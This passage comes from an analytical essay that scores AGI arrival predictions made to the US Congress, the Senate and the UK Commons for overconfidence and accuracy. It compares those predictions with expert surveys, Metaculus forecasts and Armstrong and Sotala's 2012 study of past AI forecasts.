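The claims from 2023 have been tested even less. Bengio's July range implies only about a 6% chance that AGI would have arrived by now, if the probability is spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale. The period Musk gave for AGI has not started yet.

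### Too early or too late

Blumenthal made a similar claim at a hearing 14 months later, in September 2024, so his error was probably not a slip of the tongue. According to TIME, he said that "one to three years has been the latest prediction" for AGI. That window runs from September 2025 to September 2027, so his date had moved later by up to two years.

Everyone else's claims can only be judged too early or too late against what forecasters think now. Jennings and Marcus look too late. Even the cautious answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a median of about 2057, well before 2070 or 2073. Marcus should be judged less harshly because he hardly committed to his estimate.

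The White House, Comstock and Persons cannot be judged this way because current forecasts disagree. The same experts think AGI will probably not arrive before 2039, which would make all three right, while Metaculus forecasters expect a system to pass their tests in about 2030. Musk was slightly early if the Metaculus forecasters are right and decades early if the experts are. The middle of Bengio's July range is close to the Metaculus date. Cotton-Barratt's range of 2040 to 2050, which he took from surveys, falls between the two current forecasts.

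### Too sure

Jennings, Comstock, Mahmoudian and Blumenthal were the most clearly overconfident. Each spoke as if AGI could not arrive before a certain date, or could not arrive after one. They erred in both directions, so both optimists and sceptics were overconfident. Mahmoudian's "obviously" was also far from public opinion. In an AI Policy Institute poll that same month, TIME reports, most Americans said they expected AGI within five years. She gave no argument for her claim, and a claim that most people reject needs one, even though the public is a poor guide to the date.

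Persons is harder to judge. His phrase "decades if at all" seems to exclude the early arrival that surveys allowed for, but he called an earlier date only "unlikely". Straight lines through the surveys then available give human-level AI a chance of 14% (Walsh's AI authors) or 24% (Grace and colleagues) by mid-2038. Most people would call either figure unlikely, so Persons's statement allows for an early arrival, unlike Comstock's "we are decades away". But "unlikely" also covers 1%, and a member of Congress would prepare differently for a 1% chance than for a 24% chance.

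Later in the hearing, Lipinski asked Brockman how AI would affect jobs, and Persons added that "nobody really knows the impact", according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript. Persons had less evidence about AGI and could have been just as cautious about it.

Brockman's range of ten to a hundred years has the opposite problem. It is hard to call overconfident, but it may have been too wide to be useful. Its width was normal for the time. The AI authors in Walsh's survey put 74 years between their 10% and 90% dates. Senators could conclude from Brockman's range that they had at least ten years, which is longer than most legislation needs, but they could not tell when AGI might arrive in the 90 years after that.

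Statisticians have a way of weighing width against accuracy. If a forecaster is 80% sure of a range, the penalty is

penalty = width of the range + 10 × years by which the range misses

and the lowest penalty is best. None of the speakers gave a percentage, so the table assumes that all three meant 80%.

| AGI arrives in | Brockman, 2026 to 2116 | Bengio, 2026 to 2043 | Musk, 2028 to 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
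| 2030 | 90 | 17 | 11 |
| 2045 | 90 | 37 | 161 |
| 2060 | 90 | 187 | 311 |

Brockman's range beats Bengio's only if AGI arrives after about 2050. That is roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect, so his caution may prove justified. He also spoke almost seven years before Bengio, with less evidence available. Musk's narrow window does best only if AGI arrives within a year or two of it.

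Bengio was nearly as unsure as Brockman in relative terms, because the top of his July range was about seven times the bottom, compared with ten times for Brockman's. Many forecasters of the time would have ended the July range later. The phrase "a few decades" in the statement on Schumer's website partly corrects this.

### Who said what, and when

Of the 22 claims, 11 date from 2016 to 2018 and 11 from 2023. None of the earlier claims implied that AGI was more likely than not within 20 years. In 2023, statements by Musk, Hinton and Blumenthal did, as did both of Bengio's, if we take the middle of each range.

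This change came partly from people changing their minds and partly from legislatures hearing different people. Bengio told the Senate that his own range had once been a few decades to a century, and Russell quoted Hinton saying much the same of himself. These statements are the best evidence that people changed their minds, because they compare a person's view with his earlier one. Osborne, by contrast, used nearly the same words to the Commons in 2023 as in 2016. The early claims of summer 2023 followed Metaculus rather than the surveys, which hardly moved before that October.

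The speaker's role made less difference to the claims than one might expect. Officials and legislators made six of the claims, and the three Americans among them who spoke before 2023 all said "decades". But Blumenthal, also an American legislator, predicted the earliest arrival of all. None of these four gave a range. The four claims from company figures leaned early in 2018 and 2023 but not in 2016, when the midpoint of Brockman's range was later than the survey's median. Academics and other experts made the remaining 12 claims, which ran from a few years to never, so a legislator could have inferred almost nothing about the date to expect from knowing that a witness was a professor.

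The data also do not separate the effect of a speaker's role from the effect of when they spoke. No government official in the table spoke in 2023, so we can't tell whether officials would have kept saying "decades" after ChatGPT.

### A comparison with older predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. It reduced each of the 95 to one date, using the midpoint of a range or, for a forecast with probabilities, the year by which the probability reached 50%. It then counted the years from when each prediction was made to that date.

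Armstrong and Sotala tested two common jokes about the field. The first is that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected this because only 12 of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate gave a date within five years of it. The second joke, that AI is always about 20 years away, fit the data better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

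Part of that conclusion rested on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) pointed out that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Katja Grace, who also led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, traced the error to a column that recorded how each prediction was made. One entry, used for 62 predictions, was "expert authority", which could mean an expert relying on intuition or an amateur relying on experts. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were therefore counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

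Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results.

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

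The data are sparse, but the groups do differ, with AGI researchers the most optimistic. After the correction, every group but the last still tends to say "about 20 years." The table contradicts the claim that expertise makes no difference to the dates people give, but it cannot show whether expertise makes those dates more accurate.

The same procedure, applied to ten of the claims made to legislatures, gives waits of 2 years for Blumenthal, 5 for Musk, 10 for Hassabis, 11 and 16 for Bengio's two statements, 12 for Hinton, 29 for Cotton-Barratt, 30 for Delvaux, 50 for Marcus and 55 for Brockman. Only one falls in the original band of 16 to 25 years, which suggests that legislators did not hear the old cliché. But four of the ten fall in the wider band of 10 to 25 years, close to the 36% that Armstrong found for all his groups together. All four come from Bengio's and Russell's statements.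 If "decades" means 20 years, the claims by the White House, Comstock and Persons also fall in the original band. With so few claims, the pattern depends on which band is used and how "decades" is read.

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why such predictions go wrong did not depend on the faulty column. They drew on research into expert judgement and argued that experts do well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts and gives quick feedback. Someone who predicts AGI waits decades to learn whether they were right.

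Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress by insight. People predict grind fairly well, as the record of Moore's law shows, but mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will solve a famous problem. Brockman's argument from computing power treated AGI as at least possibly a matter of grind. Marcus, Russell and Bengio all thought that ideas were missing, which on Armstrong and Sotala's reasoning calls for much wider ranges of dates. Russell gave no date, in line with that reasoning. Bengio's July range was arguably too narrow for someone who thought a breakthrough was still needed.

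*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied several well-known cases and again found that experts were generally overconfident.

### Why the claims came out as they did

One explanation is commercial, since a company that builds AI gains money and attention if people believe that AGI is near. Some company figures did give early dates outside legislatures. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg expected human-level AI in the "mid-2020s", according to TIME. Company witnesses were more guarded in front of legislators. Shortly before the House hearing, a VentureBeat interviewer asked Greg Brockman of OpenAI how far away human-level intelligence was (*OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence*, 2018). He replied that the framing of the question "isn't quite right" and turned to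 the inputs that drive AI.

OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, but in May 2023 Marcus told the Senate that it was by then "largely beholden to Microsoft". If commercial interests were driving the predictions, the predicted dates should have moved closer. Instead, in the U.S. Senate record, Altman describes GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" and OpenAI's systems as "relatively weak and deeply imperfect". A company facing regulation may have reason to sound modest, but if commercial incentives can account for both early and late dates, they do not explain much.

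Officials have a different incentive, because an agency that raises a false alarm looks foolish, while few people will remember in 2038 that it said "decades". Persons wanted Congress to be "clear-eyed" about risks and not to follow a "science-fiction-type narrative". Caution should widen a forecast's range, but "decades" excluded earlier dates. Lack of evidence seems at least as good an explanation for his forecast, since his office's report offered only what "some observers believe".

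The choice of witnesses probably mattered more. For its first AI hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee listed people from Microsoft, OpenAI, NASA, a computer science school and a cancer centre, but no professional forecasters. All three witnesses at the July 2023 Senate hearing had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as Russell told the senators. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to sign such a statement, so a panel of signatories will tend to give early dates. The link is loose, though, since Cotton-Barratt worked at an institute concerned with the same danger and gave the Commons a date in the 2040s.

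Members' questions also shaped the answers they got. Jennings made his sweeping remark about lifetimes when an MP asked about Skynet, a film scenario that is easy to dismiss with confidence. The U.S. House of Representatives (2018) planned its June hearing around AGI's "game-changing potential", yet only Lipinski asked about timing, and he asked why two witnesses disagreed, not what probability either would give. Brockman later compared thinking about AGI in 2018 to thinking about the internet in the late 1950s. He suggested that this time the story might unfold on "a much more compressed timescale", but nobody asked him how much faster he meant.

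At the July 2023 hearing, before asking his first question, which was about threats to the 2024 election, Blumenthal said that all three witnesses had described a time horizon "unimaginable just a few years ago" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). By the second round of questions, that horizon had become "a couple of years". Asking each witness for the dates by which they thought AGI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely would have taken less time than his summary and made misreporting less likely.

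Only Price, Cotton-Barratt and the White House cited a survey, though Blackwood repeated Cotton-Barratt's figure. Price and Cotton-Barratt made two of the most defensible claims in the table. The letter at the front of the White House report, however, fitted poorly with the survey the report quoted. Better use of surveys could have shown legislators the spread of opinion, but it would not have guaranteed better dates. A witness in 2018 who relied on the median of 2061 would have given a later date than most forecasters do now.

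### How much 22 claims can show

The claims are less independent than their number suggests. All three from 2018 were made on one morning in the House, and nearly all the American ones from 2023 come from three hearings within ten weeks. Hinton and Hassabis appear only because Russell quoted them. Bengio supplied two rows of the table, spoke for Hinton and LeCun in both, and influenced Blumenthal's mistaken summary. Because speakers repeated one another, the cluster of early dates in July 2023 represents closer to two or three separate opinions than five.

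The verdicts also depend on how vague terms are interpreted. If "decades" means at least 30 years, the White House's claim runs to 2046 and Comstock's to 2048, and both are more likely to fail. If Bengio's "few years" means five, the range he gave in July had not yet begun by December 2026. Even the one settled verdict depends on taking "a couple" to mean two.
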